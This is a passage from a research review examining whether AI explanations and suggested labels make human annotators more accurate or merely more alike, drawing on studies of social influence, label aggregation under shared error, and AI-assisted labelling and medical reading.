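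*The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) poses a larger challenge, because people in its experiment could also exchange reasons. Participants estimated 16 quantities, discussed each one online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, and then estimated again. Second estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions, both when participants were paid for their own accuracy and when they were paid for the group's. The estimates were also less spread out on most questions. A control group that answered twice without discussion did not improve significantly on any question. This supports the suspicion that a second look alone would not have produced the convergence in ReasonScaffold.

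People with the best first estimates changed them less than other members of their group on 12 of the 16 questions, and those with the worst changed theirs more on all 16. For explanations to help, annotators who are wrong likewise need to change their labels more than those who are right.

Gürçay and colleagues also found a benefit in the Zurich data when they reanalysed it with their own measure and tests. They reached much the same conclusions as the Zurich team when they applied that team's measure to their own data, so the dispute is largely about measurement. The main tests in Gürçay's study compare the errors of individuals, so part of the improvement may come from convergence. Still, the experiment is good evidence that exchanging reasons can help people who know different things.

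With a shared explanation, by contrast, all the influence comes from one source. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that influence reliably improved group estimates in decentralised networks, where no member had outsized influence. In centralised networks it made them worse, according to a summary of the experiment in Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*

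Centralised influence can also help. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including those in Zurich and Pennsylvania. Centralised influence tended to help when a few of the first estimates were far too high, since these can dominate a simple average, and to hurt when the estimates were spread more evenly around their centre. With two labels, every wrong answer is equally wrong, so this benefit has no obvious counterpart in labelling.

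### What shared error does to combined labels

Datasets often combine several annotators' labels by majority vote. If three annotators choose between two labels, are each right 80% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If all three always follow the same explanation, and it is right 80% of the time, the majority is also right 80% of the time, which is no better than one annotator alone.

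More elaborate methods estimate how reliable each annotator is. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the best-known one for errors in patient records, where the true answer may be unavailable. The method alternates between two steps:

1. Given the current estimates of each annotator's error rates and of how common each label is, calculate the probability of each possible true label for every item.
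2. Given those probabilities, estimate the error rates and label frequencies again.

It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when annotators have different systematic biases. In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), with three labels per item and annotators who missed one class more often than the other, the method recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for majority vote. But the simulation did not cover annotators who had all read the same misleading text.

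Dawid and Skene's method assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent once the true label is fixed. Suppose three annotators are each 90% accurate, "positive" and "negative" labels are equally common, and all three choose "positive". Each vote multiplies the odds in favour of "positive" by nine, so the method puts them at 729 to 1. If all three followed the same explanation, and it is right 90% of the time, the odds should be 9 to 1.

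Shared error also distorts estimates of annotators' reliability. Four annotators might always follow an explanation that is 85% accurate, while a fifth ignores it and is 90% accurate. If her mistakes are unrelated to the explanation's, she agrees with the other four on 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 78% of items. Estimates based on agreement would put the four close to perfect and her at about 78%, although she is the most accurate of the five.

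The 500 sentences show the same problem on a smaller scale. If the annotators' errors were independent, a kappa of 0.976 would imply that each annotator is 99.4% accurate and that practically none of the 494 agreed labels are wrong. In the three cases above, 44, 57 or 70 of those labels are wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured shared error among language models in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, which had 15 models judge whether claims were true. If one judge wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both will accept the same 0.5% when their errors are independent, but 5% when their errors overlap as much as possible. In the study, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

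The results of Gorbett and colleagues suggest that giving each annotator an explanation from a different model would only slightly reduce this problem. In one test, where they read the models' judgements from internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

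Adding annotators may not solve the problem either. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) give an example with three annotators in which a method that assumes independence gives the wrong label a probability close to 1, even though it uses each annotator's exact accuracy. They also prove that such a method can keep mislabelling a constant share of items however many annotators it uses, even if each is better than chance. This happens when the annotators sometimes all become more likely to give the wrong answer at the same time. Their alternative estimates how strongly each pair of annotators tends to vote alike, and it outperformed the classical methods on three real datasets.

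### Modelling the shared bias

*JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a quality-control method of the same name that accounts for two reasons reviewers might agree on a label. The label may be right, or a shared bias may lead them to support a wrong one. The method keeps a probability for each combination of whether the label is right and whether reviewers share a bias. It uses these probabilities to decide whether to accept the label, ask for another review, obtain a new label, send the item to an arbitrator or leave it unresolved.

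In their model, a reviewer's vote depends on the strength of the evidence, w, and the push from the shared bias, d. With σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), the probability that a reviewer supports the current label is

- σ(w) if the label is right and there is no bias,
- σ(−w) if the label is wrong and there is no bias,
- σ(d − w) if the label is wrong and the bias favours it.

If w is 1 and d is 2, these probabilities are 73%, 27% and 73%. The first and third are identical, so no number of such reviews can distinguish a right label from a wrong one that benefits from the bias. Yang and colleagues prove that whenever d is greater than w, a method that assumes independence assigns ever higher confidence to the wrong label.

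JABER's confidence stops rising instead. For example, if it starts with a 70% probability that the label is right and a 30% probability that the bias is present, endless reviews in this situation can raise its confidence in the label to at most 84%. At that point the project needs a different source of evidence, such as a new label from someone less affected by the bias.

The researchers first tested JABER on simulated data. When wrong labels carried a high penalty, JABER accepted fewer of them in all six settings than the version that assumed independence, for example 4.5% against 15.2%. When the penalty was low, it accepted as many or more, because it minimises the total penalty rather than the number of errors. The simulations favoured JABER because they used the same equations as it does, with known values for the bias.

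A second test more closely resembles the case of annotators who share an explanation, although its reviewers were language models. For each of 40 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the reviewers received the same background text, which was sometimes misleading. JABER's final labels were all correct, while the version that assumed independence made one mistake, a difference too small to mean much. A fixed rule that obtained a new label and went to arbitration if it differed from the old one also made no mistakes, but it cost about 44% more than JABER.

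One of the claims was that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. The book was published that day, so the initial label, "refuted", was correct. But the background text gave the date as 22 September, and both the reviewer and the model that supplied a new label accepted the claim. JABER then gave the wrong label a 0.756 probability of being correct. It still sent the claim to arbitration, where a model that had not seen the background text looked up the evidence and restored the correct label.

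Yang and colleagues also examined existing records of model judgements. On deliberately tricky items from LLMBar, a test of how well models judge answers, follow-up judgements supported 68.8% of correct initial choices and 68.5% of incorrect ones, so their support gave almost no indication of whether a choice was correct. On another dataset, LLMJudge, support was 17 points higher for correct labels. Researchers therefore have to measure how informative a further judgement is for each task, using some items whose correct labels are known. For the FEVER test, Yang and colleagues used 16 such claims to set JABER's parameters.

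## What have other labelling studies measured besides agreement?

Three years before ReasonScaffold, Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023) ran a very similar experiment in *Closing the Loop*. As in ReasonScaffold, annotators saw a model's reasons without its label, and agreement rose. Unlike the Minnesota researchers, Bertaglia and colleagues also checked some labels against known answers and counted how often annotators chose the same label as the model.

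### Sponsored posts on Instagram

The annotators read the captions of 200 Instagram posts and decided whether each post was sponsored, meaning the influencer had received money, free products or some other benefit for promoting something. The eleven volunteers were three beginners, four people with some annotation experience and four legal experts on advertising rules. Seven people labelled the posts from the captions alone, and eight labelled them with the help of explanations from GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Four people did both. A typical explanation listed key words, such as a brand's account name, and gave a sentence or two of reasons, for example that a discount code suggested a partnership.

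| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Posts on which everyone agreed | 46.5% | 54.5% |
| Share of labels that were "sponsored" | 54.6% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy on openly disclosed advertisements | 90.62% | 93.75% |
| Posts on which the majority label matched the model's | 85.5% | 90.5% |

Bertaglia and colleagues write in their abstract that explanations consistently improve "inter-annotator agreement and annotation accuracy". The accuracy claim is based on the fourth row. About 15% of the posts openly disclosed that they were sponsored, for example with the hashtag #ad, so their correct label was beyond dispute. The researchers used these posts to check that annotators were paying attention.

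The improvement in that row appears to come from a single post. All the accuracy figures for annotators are multiples of 1/32, so 90.62% is 29 out of 32 and 93.75% is 30 out of 32. Non-experts scored 30 both with and without explanations, while legal experts scored 31 without them and 32 with them. The score of 29 for everyone without explanations is lower than that of either subgroup, so it cannot be an average over annotators. That score would make sense if a post counted as detected only when every member of the group labelled it "sponsored". If so, the whole gain comes from one disclosure that a legal expert missed, and the experts who saw explanations were not the same people as those who worked without them.

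Even a large gain on the disclosed posts would have been weak evidence that explanations improve accuracy, because all of these posts have the same correct label. Someone who labels everything "sponsored" gets all of them right. Annotators with explanations used that label more often, and the researchers had instructed the model to favour it when uncertain. They would have needed posts known not to be sponsored to detect false alarms.

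The model did raise many false alarms in a separate test. Bertaglia and colleagues tried it on 1,283 other posts, which four annotators had labelled, and found that it caught 89% of the undisclosed advertisements. They also report its F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the true cases of a label the model finds, and how many of its uses of that label are right. The model scored 0.76 for sponsored posts and 0.64 for the others. Since 654 posts were sponsored and 629 were not, these scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 300 of the 629, and that its overall accuracy was about 71%. Annotators who follow such a model will catch more hidden advertisements and also accuse more innocent influencers. (The annotators who supplied the reference labels for this test agreed only moderately, with an alpha of 0.53, so some of the false alarms may have been correct.)

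Bertaglia and colleagues caution that "higher agreement does not necessarily imply higher accuracy", since a group could consistently make the same wrong judgement. They say they cannot reliably conclude which group performed best. This is a fair reading of their results, but it doesn't support the claim in the abstract.

One comparison suggests that explanations made annotators more accurate. The researchers estimate that about 65% of the 200 posts were sponsored, based on labels law students had given them for an earlier project. With explanations, the share of posts that annotators labelled "sponsored" moved closer to that estimate. But the share could have moved closer even if annotators had changed their labels on the wrong posts.

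### Movement towards the model's labels

The last row of the table shows whether annotators moved towards the model's label, which they had never seen. The Minnesota experiment did not measure this. The match with the model's label rose by five percentage points for all annotators, and from 77.5% to 92% for the legal experts.

The experts' figures compare two different pairs of people, so the increase may partly reflect who was in each pair. The 92% must include posts on which the two experts with explanations split, because two people have a majority only when they agree, and these two agreed on 83% of the posts. Bertaglia and colleagues do not explain how they counted the split posts.

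The four people who labelled the posts both with and without explanations provide a better comparison. Their majority label matched the model's on 78.5% of posts without explanations and 87% with them, a difference of 17 posts. Their share of "sponsored" labels rose only from 53.1% to 54.5%, or by 11 labels out of 800, so some labels must have changed from "sponsored" to "non-sponsored". Sudheendra and Srivastava took revisions in both directions as a sign that their annotators were not following the model, but in this group labels changed in both directions and agreement with the model still rose.

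These annotators may have been right to follow the explanations. Bertaglia and colleagues conclude that explanations biased the group towards the model's predictions, but leave the effect on label quality to future research. Annotators may also have remembered some posts from one round to the next.

In a survey, all eight people who had seen the explanations found the highlighted words helpful, but only three found the reasoning helpful. This fits the idea that an explanation makes people agree by directing them to the same cue, and suggests that a simpler tool for highlighting words might have worked as well. Seven of the eight also felt more confident, but this doesn't show that they were right more often.

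The movement was much larger in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), which showed people a model's labels instead of explanations. The study recruited 410 crowdworkers to tag excerpts from community conversations with themes. The main dataset had 200 excerpts about health and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic, and 20 themes, such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people tagged each excerpt. Some crowdworkers worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggested tags as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the screen.

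Schroeder and colleagues counted a tag as the group's decision if at least three of the five people chose it. Unaided groups chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had produced for the same excerpts. Groups that saw the tags chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The share that all five people chose rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the tags were already highlighted.

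The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the data. Unaided groups applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to only four excerpts, making it the rarest personal motive for getting vaccinated. With plain-text suggestions, the number rose to 19, level with the second most common motive.

People with suggestions were no faster, though they also had to answer an extra question about whether the suggestions were useful. In most comparisons, they felt they understood the task better. Their failure rate on test questions did not change significantly. However, the researchers had chosen test questions on which nearly everyone in a pilot had agreed, so the questions could detect carelessness but not poor judgement on difficult excerpts.

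### Scoring a model on labels it influenced

Researchers often test models against human labels, but the test is partly circular if the labellers have seen the model's suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues measured how much this matters by scoring the same GPT-4 tags twice. The average F1 score over the 20 themes was 0.47 against the decisions of unaided groups and 0.79 against those of groups that had seen the tags. Llama 3.1's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. For the theme "health education and support", GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

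Schroeder and colleagues call the higher scores inflated, which assumes that the unaided labels were better. The experiment did not test this. Unaided people showed only low to medium agreement on the themes, so a model could have scored poorly against their labels and still been right fairly often. Schroeder and colleagues are more careful about reliability, writing that assistance "inherently increases measures of interrater reliability" when several annotators see the same suggestions, and that anyone who treats the increase as a good sign must be confident that the model is more correct than people are. The experiment is strong evidence that the suggestions influenced annotators, but without a separate gold standard it cannot show whether the labels got worse.

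An older study, *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), did test this. It examined a practice used to build many language datasets long before LLMs, in which people correct the output of automatic tools. The tools in this study were Turbo and RBG, two parsers, which are programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Five students with months of training annotated 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student annotated the grammar from scratch and another reviewed the result. A third reviewed Turbo's output, and a fourth reviewed RBG's. The reviewers did not know whether they were correcting a person's work or a program's.

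This produced three answer keys for the same sentences. The next table shows, for each key, the share of words that each parser connected to the correct word with the correct grammatical relation.

| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation, reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, reviewed | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, reviewed | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well on the human key, but each beat the other by about four points on the key made from its own output. Each also scored two or three points higher on the other parser's key than on the human one. Taking suggestions from one tool and testing another therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it, because tools share some mistakes.

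The fifth student then compared the keys wherever they differed, without knowing where each version came from. This judge preferred the human key to the Turbo-based one in 62% to 64% of cases, depending on the type of label, and to the RBG-based one in 57% to 61%. So the parsers' influence probably made the labels worse. The damage came mainly from choices that only one parser made. When a reviewer approved such a choice, the judge preferred the human version in 74% to 85% of cases, compared with 52% to 58% when both parsers made the same choice. Berzak and colleagues suggest that people review the parts where several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch.

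The comparison was somewhat unequal because two people had worked on each sentence in the human key but only one on each sentence in the parser-based keys. The judge had also trained with the other students and may have shared their habits. Still, a blind comparison is a much better test of the labels than the parsers' scores or the annotators' agreement.

Researchers still check LLMs by having people correct their output. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) asked two annotators to correct a model's emotion labels for 40 Polish texts, then tried a blind version that hid the model's labels. Agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing the labels and had the annotators check another 160 texts. The small drop is some evidence that seeing the model's labels had not caused most of the agreement, although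 the annotators could have agreed equally often on different labels in the two versions. Final agreement was slightly higher between the model and each annotator (0.82 and 0.80 on the study's measure) than between the two annotators (0.79).

Approval tasks have a similar problem. Islam and Goldwasser (2025), in *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?*, showed annotators a model's labels and explanations for the moral views in posts about vaccination. Annotators clicked "yes" if they judged a label correct and replaced it if not. Islam and Goldwasser report that the model's help improves accuracy. Approvals alone could not show this, because an annotator who overlooks a wrong label also clicks "yes".

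*WhoSaidIt* (2026) labels what texts reveal about their writers. Its annotators see the model's output only after giving their own first judgement, so a set of uninfluenced labels remains for comparison. The paper also gives examples of clues that people had missed but the model identified, such as the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the writer is vegetarian. An expert relabelled a subset of items chosen for disagreement, and these labels served as the reference. This is a good way to find individual oversights, but it would miss any item on which everyone had made the same mistake.

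### Checking suggestions against expert labels

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a value "according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, which let them decide which ones would be wrong. Experts had established the gold-standard value for every item beforehand.

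Each person checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven. Four of those came with a wrong suggestion and three with a correct one. Beck and colleagues call accepting a wrong suggestion undercorrection and rejecting a correct one overcorrection. On average, participants judged about two-thirds of the suggestions correctly. That is only moderately good, since a person who rejected every suggestion would have scored 57%.

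How well people did depended heavily on the type of error:

| Problem with the suggested value | Participants who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number, such as one with two digits confused | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or category of emissions | about 77% |
| Number that did not meet the task's definition | 31% |
| None, but hard to verify (the BlackBerry table) | 21% |

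People were good at spotting a number that did not match the table but poor at spotting one that was in the table but broke a rule, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. For the BlackBerry table, they needed to know two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity. Most did not know them, and 79% rejected a correct value.

If 82% of people give one answer and 18% the other, as with the misspelt or invented numbers, two people picked at random will agree 0.82² + 0.18² = 70% of the time. For the BlackBerry table, they will agree 0.79² + 0.21² = 67% of the time. The two rates are close, even though most people were right in the first case and wrong in the second. The BlackBerry suggestion was correct, so the shared error came from a gap in people's knowledge, not from following the AI.

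Attitudes to AI also affected accuracy. At least a week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Sceptics rejected more correct suggestions, but they had an advantage in this experiment because most of the scored suggestions were wrong. With a model that was right 95% of the time, rejecting correct suggestions would have lowered their accuracy more.

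Some obvious remedies had little effect. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference, and neither did starting with three wrong suggestions instead of three correct ones. When people had to supply the correct value after rejecting a suggestion, they rejected fewer, so they missed more errors but also made fewer unnecessary corrections. Their overall accuracy barely changed (68% with the requirement, 66% without).

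The experiment had no group that read the tables without suggestions, as Beck and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore shows which errors reviewers miss, but not whether they would have done better unaided. Beck and colleagues also criticise earlier studies for using agreement as evidence that machine suggestions produce good data.

### Studies that measured both

The most useful studies for this question report agreement and accuracy both with and without assistance. An early example comes from the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English text in which every word is tagged as a noun, verb or other part of speech. In 1993, Marcus and colleagues compared people who tagged text from scratch with people who corrected a program's tags. *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010) reports that the people who started from scratch took twice as long,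 disagreed twice as often and made about 50% more errors against a gold standard.

Fort and Sagot had two annotators tag 50 sentences from scratch and later tag them again by correcting a program's tags. Half the sentences used tags from a good tagger, which was right on 96.4% of words, and the rest used tags from a weak one, which was right on 81.6%. The table gives agreement as π, a coefficient similar to kappa. The π value for tagging from scratch covers all 50 sentences.

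| | Agreement (π) | Accuracy of annotator 1 | Accuracy of annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good tagger: from scratch | 0.947 | 98.4% | 94.1% |
| Good tagger: correcting its tags | 0.983 | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| Weak tagger: from scratch | 0.947 | 98.1% | 94.6% |
| Weak tagger: correcting its tags | 0.944 | 95.8% | 95.2% |

With the good tagger, agreement and average accuracy both rose, though the gain in accuracy came entirely from the less accurate annotator. With the weak tagger, agreement hardly changed, but the better annotator became 2.3 points less accurate, which π alone would not have shown.

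The figures also allow a rough estimate of shared errors. With the good tagger, the two annotators' error rates add up to 4.7% of words, but a π of 0.983 means that they disagreed on only about 1.6%. They must therefore have given the same wrong tag to about 1.5% of words. From scratch, their error rates add up to about 7.4% and they disagreed on about 5%, so they shared a wrong tag on about 1.2%. The tagger helped to remove mistakes that only one annotator had made and left the shared ones roughly as they were. (The difference between 1.2% and 1.5% is only a word or two in about 500, and some of these "errors" may be mistakes in the gold standard, which Fort and Sagot found to be imperfect.)

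The types of mistakes the annotators made also changed. When tagging from scratch, annotator 1 made scattered errors. When correcting the good tagger, the same annotator tended to label past participles as adjectives, a mistake the tagger also tended to make. Both annotators said they had concentrated less when correcting tags.

Recent evidence comes mostly from medicine, where studies of AI assistance usually have a gold standard. Much of this software marks or scores images instead of writing explanations, but several readers do see the same output. *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* had five clinicians look for fractures with and without AI. Agreement rose from a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49 to 0.61. For the three less experienced clinicians, the average AUROC rose from 0.735 to 0.818. (AUROC is the probability that a reader rates a random image with a fracture as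 more suspicious than a random image without one.) These three found more of the fractures and raised fewer false alarms, so they had not simply become readier to report a fracture, a possibility that the disclosed Instagram posts could not rule out.

Agreement rose even more in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, from 0.52 to 0.74 per examination. In 86 cases, at least five radiologists contradicted the AI, and they were right in 76. This shows that experts can resist a wrong suggestion. But the count leaves out cases in which most radiologists agreed with the AI when it was wrong, so it doesn't measure shared error.

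In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, agreement between readers rose from 0.26 to 0.72 on Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation. Agreement did not rise in *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, where six radiologists reading prostate scans had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.584 without AI and 0.573 with it. The AI could do little to make their scores more alike because they hardly ever changed them after seeing its output. Kappa between each radiologist's scores with and without AI was at least 0.965, and one expert changed nothing.

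Kappa can measure an annotator's agreement with a reference answer as well as agreement between annotators. *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification* reports that kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.71 for one junior surgeon who used AI to judge skeletal maturity from X-rays. This kappa compares the surgeon with a consensus of experts, so it is another measure of accuracy, which rose from 72% to 86%.

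The same confusion arises in the study closest to labelling text with an LLM's explanations. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four radiologists to sort deposits in the neck arteries into six types, using only the text of scan reports. The radiologists worked first alone and later with the output of two language models, the small Qwen3-8B and the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The results show that kappa for agreement with the gold standard, which experts had set from the same reports, rose from 0.231 to 0.775. In a summary of the main findings, however, Wang and colleagues describe this rise as better consistency between readers. The study therefore provides strong evidence about correctness but none about whether the radiologists' labels became more alike.

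| | Alone | With Qwen3-8B | With DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two junior radiologists | 61.8% | 83.1% | 87.8% |
| Two senior radiologists | 77.0% | 87.5% | 92.3% |
| All four | 69.4% | 85.3% | 90.0% |

The table shows the share of 400 arteries that the radiologists classified correctly. On a larger set of reports that included these, DeepSeek-R1 alone was right 87.4% of the time. With the model's help, the juniors were about as accurate as the model, as they would have been if they had copied it. The seniors did better with the model than either they or the model did alone, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes.

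Wang and colleagues also checked whether correct answers became wrong with the models' help. Of the juniors' 800 classifications, 33 were right without help but wrong with it, apparently when the help came from DeepSeek-R1. Since the number of correct answers rose from 494 to 702, another 241 must have gone from wrong to right. The juniors corrected 79% of their wrong answers and changed 7% of their right answers to wrong ones. The 33 new errors mostly concerned the boundaries between neighbouring types, in reports with ambiguous wording.

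Part of the improvement may be due to practice, because the radiologists always worked alone first. Part may also come from the written classification criteria in the models' instructions. Adding these criteria raised Qwen3-8B's own accuracy from 38.9% to 81.5%. None of the four radiologists specialised in the blood vessels of the head and neck, so a sheet with the same criteria might have helped them too, but the study had no group that received only the criteria.

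## Do people follow explanations that are wrong?

The radiologists who classified deposits in neck arteries had help from a model that was right about 87% of the time. Their accuracy rose on average, but the average doesn't show what happened on the reports that the model got wrong. Other researchers have examined such cases separately, using questions with known answers. Most of these experiments concern fact-checking, trivia or medical diagnosis, and they compare participants with the right answer, not with each other. They still matter for labelling because they show how readily people give up a right answer after reading an argument for a wrong one. If several annotators do this on the same item, they make the same error.

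### One-sided explanations

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which crowdworkers judged whether claims were true or false. Half of the claims were false, and their writers had tried to make them hard to check. One group saw only the claims, while another also saw a paragraph with GPT-3.5's verdict and reasons. The verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

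The explanations raised overall accuracy from 59% to 74%. On claims where the model was right, people who read its explanation were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for those who saw only the claim. On claims where the model was wrong, reading its explanation lowered accuracy from 49%, which is about chance, to 35%.

A third group read ten passages from Wikipedia instead of an explanation. They were about as accurate overall (73%) and did better on the claims the model got wrong (54%), but they took two and a half minutes per claim instead of one. Each group had only 16 people, so small differences between them mean little.

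These participants saw the verdict and the reasons together, so they may have followed either. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight hard questions with two possible answers each, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. An invented assistant called Theta answered every question and was wrong on half of them. Some of its answers came alone, and others came with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. To get an explanation for a wrong answer, the researchers asked ChatGPT why that answer was correct.

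The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the assistant.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Assistant wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each response justified its answer. Explanations of right answers scored 5.52 on average and explanations of wrong ones 5.51, so people apparently saw no difference in quality.

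The figures for wrong answers are high partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right, so they don't show how often people follow wrong answers in general. Explanations raised overall accuracy slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7%, because they increased agreement with right answers more than with wrong ones, though that difference could be due to chance.

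Kim and colleagues did not measure how often participants agreed with each other, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If everyone was equally likely to follow the assistant on every question, two people who read the same explanation would give the same answer 66% of the time when the assistant was right (0.782² + 0.218²) and 72% when it was wrong (0.828² + 0.172²). On this estimate, a researcher who measured only agreement would conclude that the wrong explanations worked better.

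### What reasons add to a suggested label

Two larger experiments compared people who saw a model's recommendation alone with people who also saw its reasons. The first, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), asked 320 people to predict from a short table of facts whether a student would pass a course, or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right in two-thirds to three-quarters of cases. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. After each answer, participants learned whether they had been right.

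Accuracy hardly differed between the groups, although the researchers had expected it to fall as the explanations became more persuasive. People followed the model's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. Persuasive language brought no further increase, and people followed the model less often with the most persuasive explanations than with the neutral ones, perhaps because they found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

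People followed a fairly good model more often without becoming more accurate, which is a little odd. If the model is right 70% of the time and people follow it five percentage points more often on right and wrong predictions alike, their accuracy should rise by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. A gain that small would be easy to miss in groups of 80. But when Marusich and colleagues looked at right and wrong predictions separately, they found that much of the extra reliance was on the wrong ones. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

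The explanations in this experiment could hardly have helped people spot mistakes. They contained the same facts as the table, and nobody can verify from a student's study time and absences whether she passed.

The second experiment took place in a real competition, a health equity contest run by MIT Solve. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals submitted to the contest. Of the evaluators, 72 were experts and 156 were not, according to *The Future of Decision-Making*, a Harvard Business School AI Institute summary of an earlier version of the paper. One group worked without AI, one saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and one saw the recommendation with written reasons.

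The main result changed between versions of the paper. In the 2025 version, both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, and adding reasons to the recommendation did not improve decisions further. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in the 2026 version, the recommendation alone improved decisions but the recommendation with reasons did not. Both versions support the conclusion that the reasons added nothing useful. The claim that they cancelled the recommendation's benefit is newer and deserves more caution.

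The 2026 version also shows in more detail how the reasons changed decisions. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary, reports roughly 75% agreement with the model in both groups that saw its recommendations and 54% in the group that did not, so the reasons can have changed the overall rate of agreement only slightly. They mattered mostly when the model recommended rejection. Evaluators who read the reasons were more likely to follow that advice, and they rejected more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced.

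A labelling project could have the same problem. If a model argues more convincingly for one label than for another, annotators who read its explanations will all lean towards that label. However, the "errors" in this experiment are judgements that differ from those of four experts, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded.

### Arguments for and against

People might resist a bad argument more easily on subjects they know well. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Arguments that Alter Minds* with 100 multiple-choice questions about common sense, keeping one right and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o then wrote one argument for and one against each answer. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was "bedroom", and the argument against it was that many people share their bedroom.

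Raters saw one answer at a time, with an argument for it, an argument against it, or both. They rated how plausible the answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers collected 3,000 ratings and compared them with ratings from an earlier study in which people saw no arguments. The next table averages the results over the two sets of questions.

| | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
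|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 4.23 | 3.88 | 3.00 | 3.53 |
| Wrong answers | 2.38 | 2.84 | 1.91 | 2.32 |
| Difference | 1.85 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.21 |

Arguments for wrong answers raised their ratings by almost half a point, and arguments against right answers lowered their ratings by more than a point. Surprisingly, arguments for right answers also lowered their ratings, by about a third of a point. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt that it is obvious. Part of the drop may also be because the ratings being compared came from two different groups of raters.

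One comparison avoids that problem because it uses only ratings from the new experiment. Raters who saw an argument for an answer rated that answer about 0.9 points higher than raters who saw an argument against it, whether the answer was right or wrong. The arguments were therefore about equally persuasive whichever side was correct.

When people saw both arguments, their ratings still separated right answers from wrong ones much less than when they saw none. Right answers scored 0.65 to 0.75 points lower, depending on the set of questions, while wrong answers scored about the same (0.05 higher in one set and 0.17 lower in the other). Seeing both arguments seems to have made raters less sure of things they had rightly found obvious.

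These are average ratings, so they don't show whether raters became more alike. But they do suggest that if all annotators read the same one-sided argument from a model, their ratings would tend to shift together, in a direction that depends on which side the argument supported.

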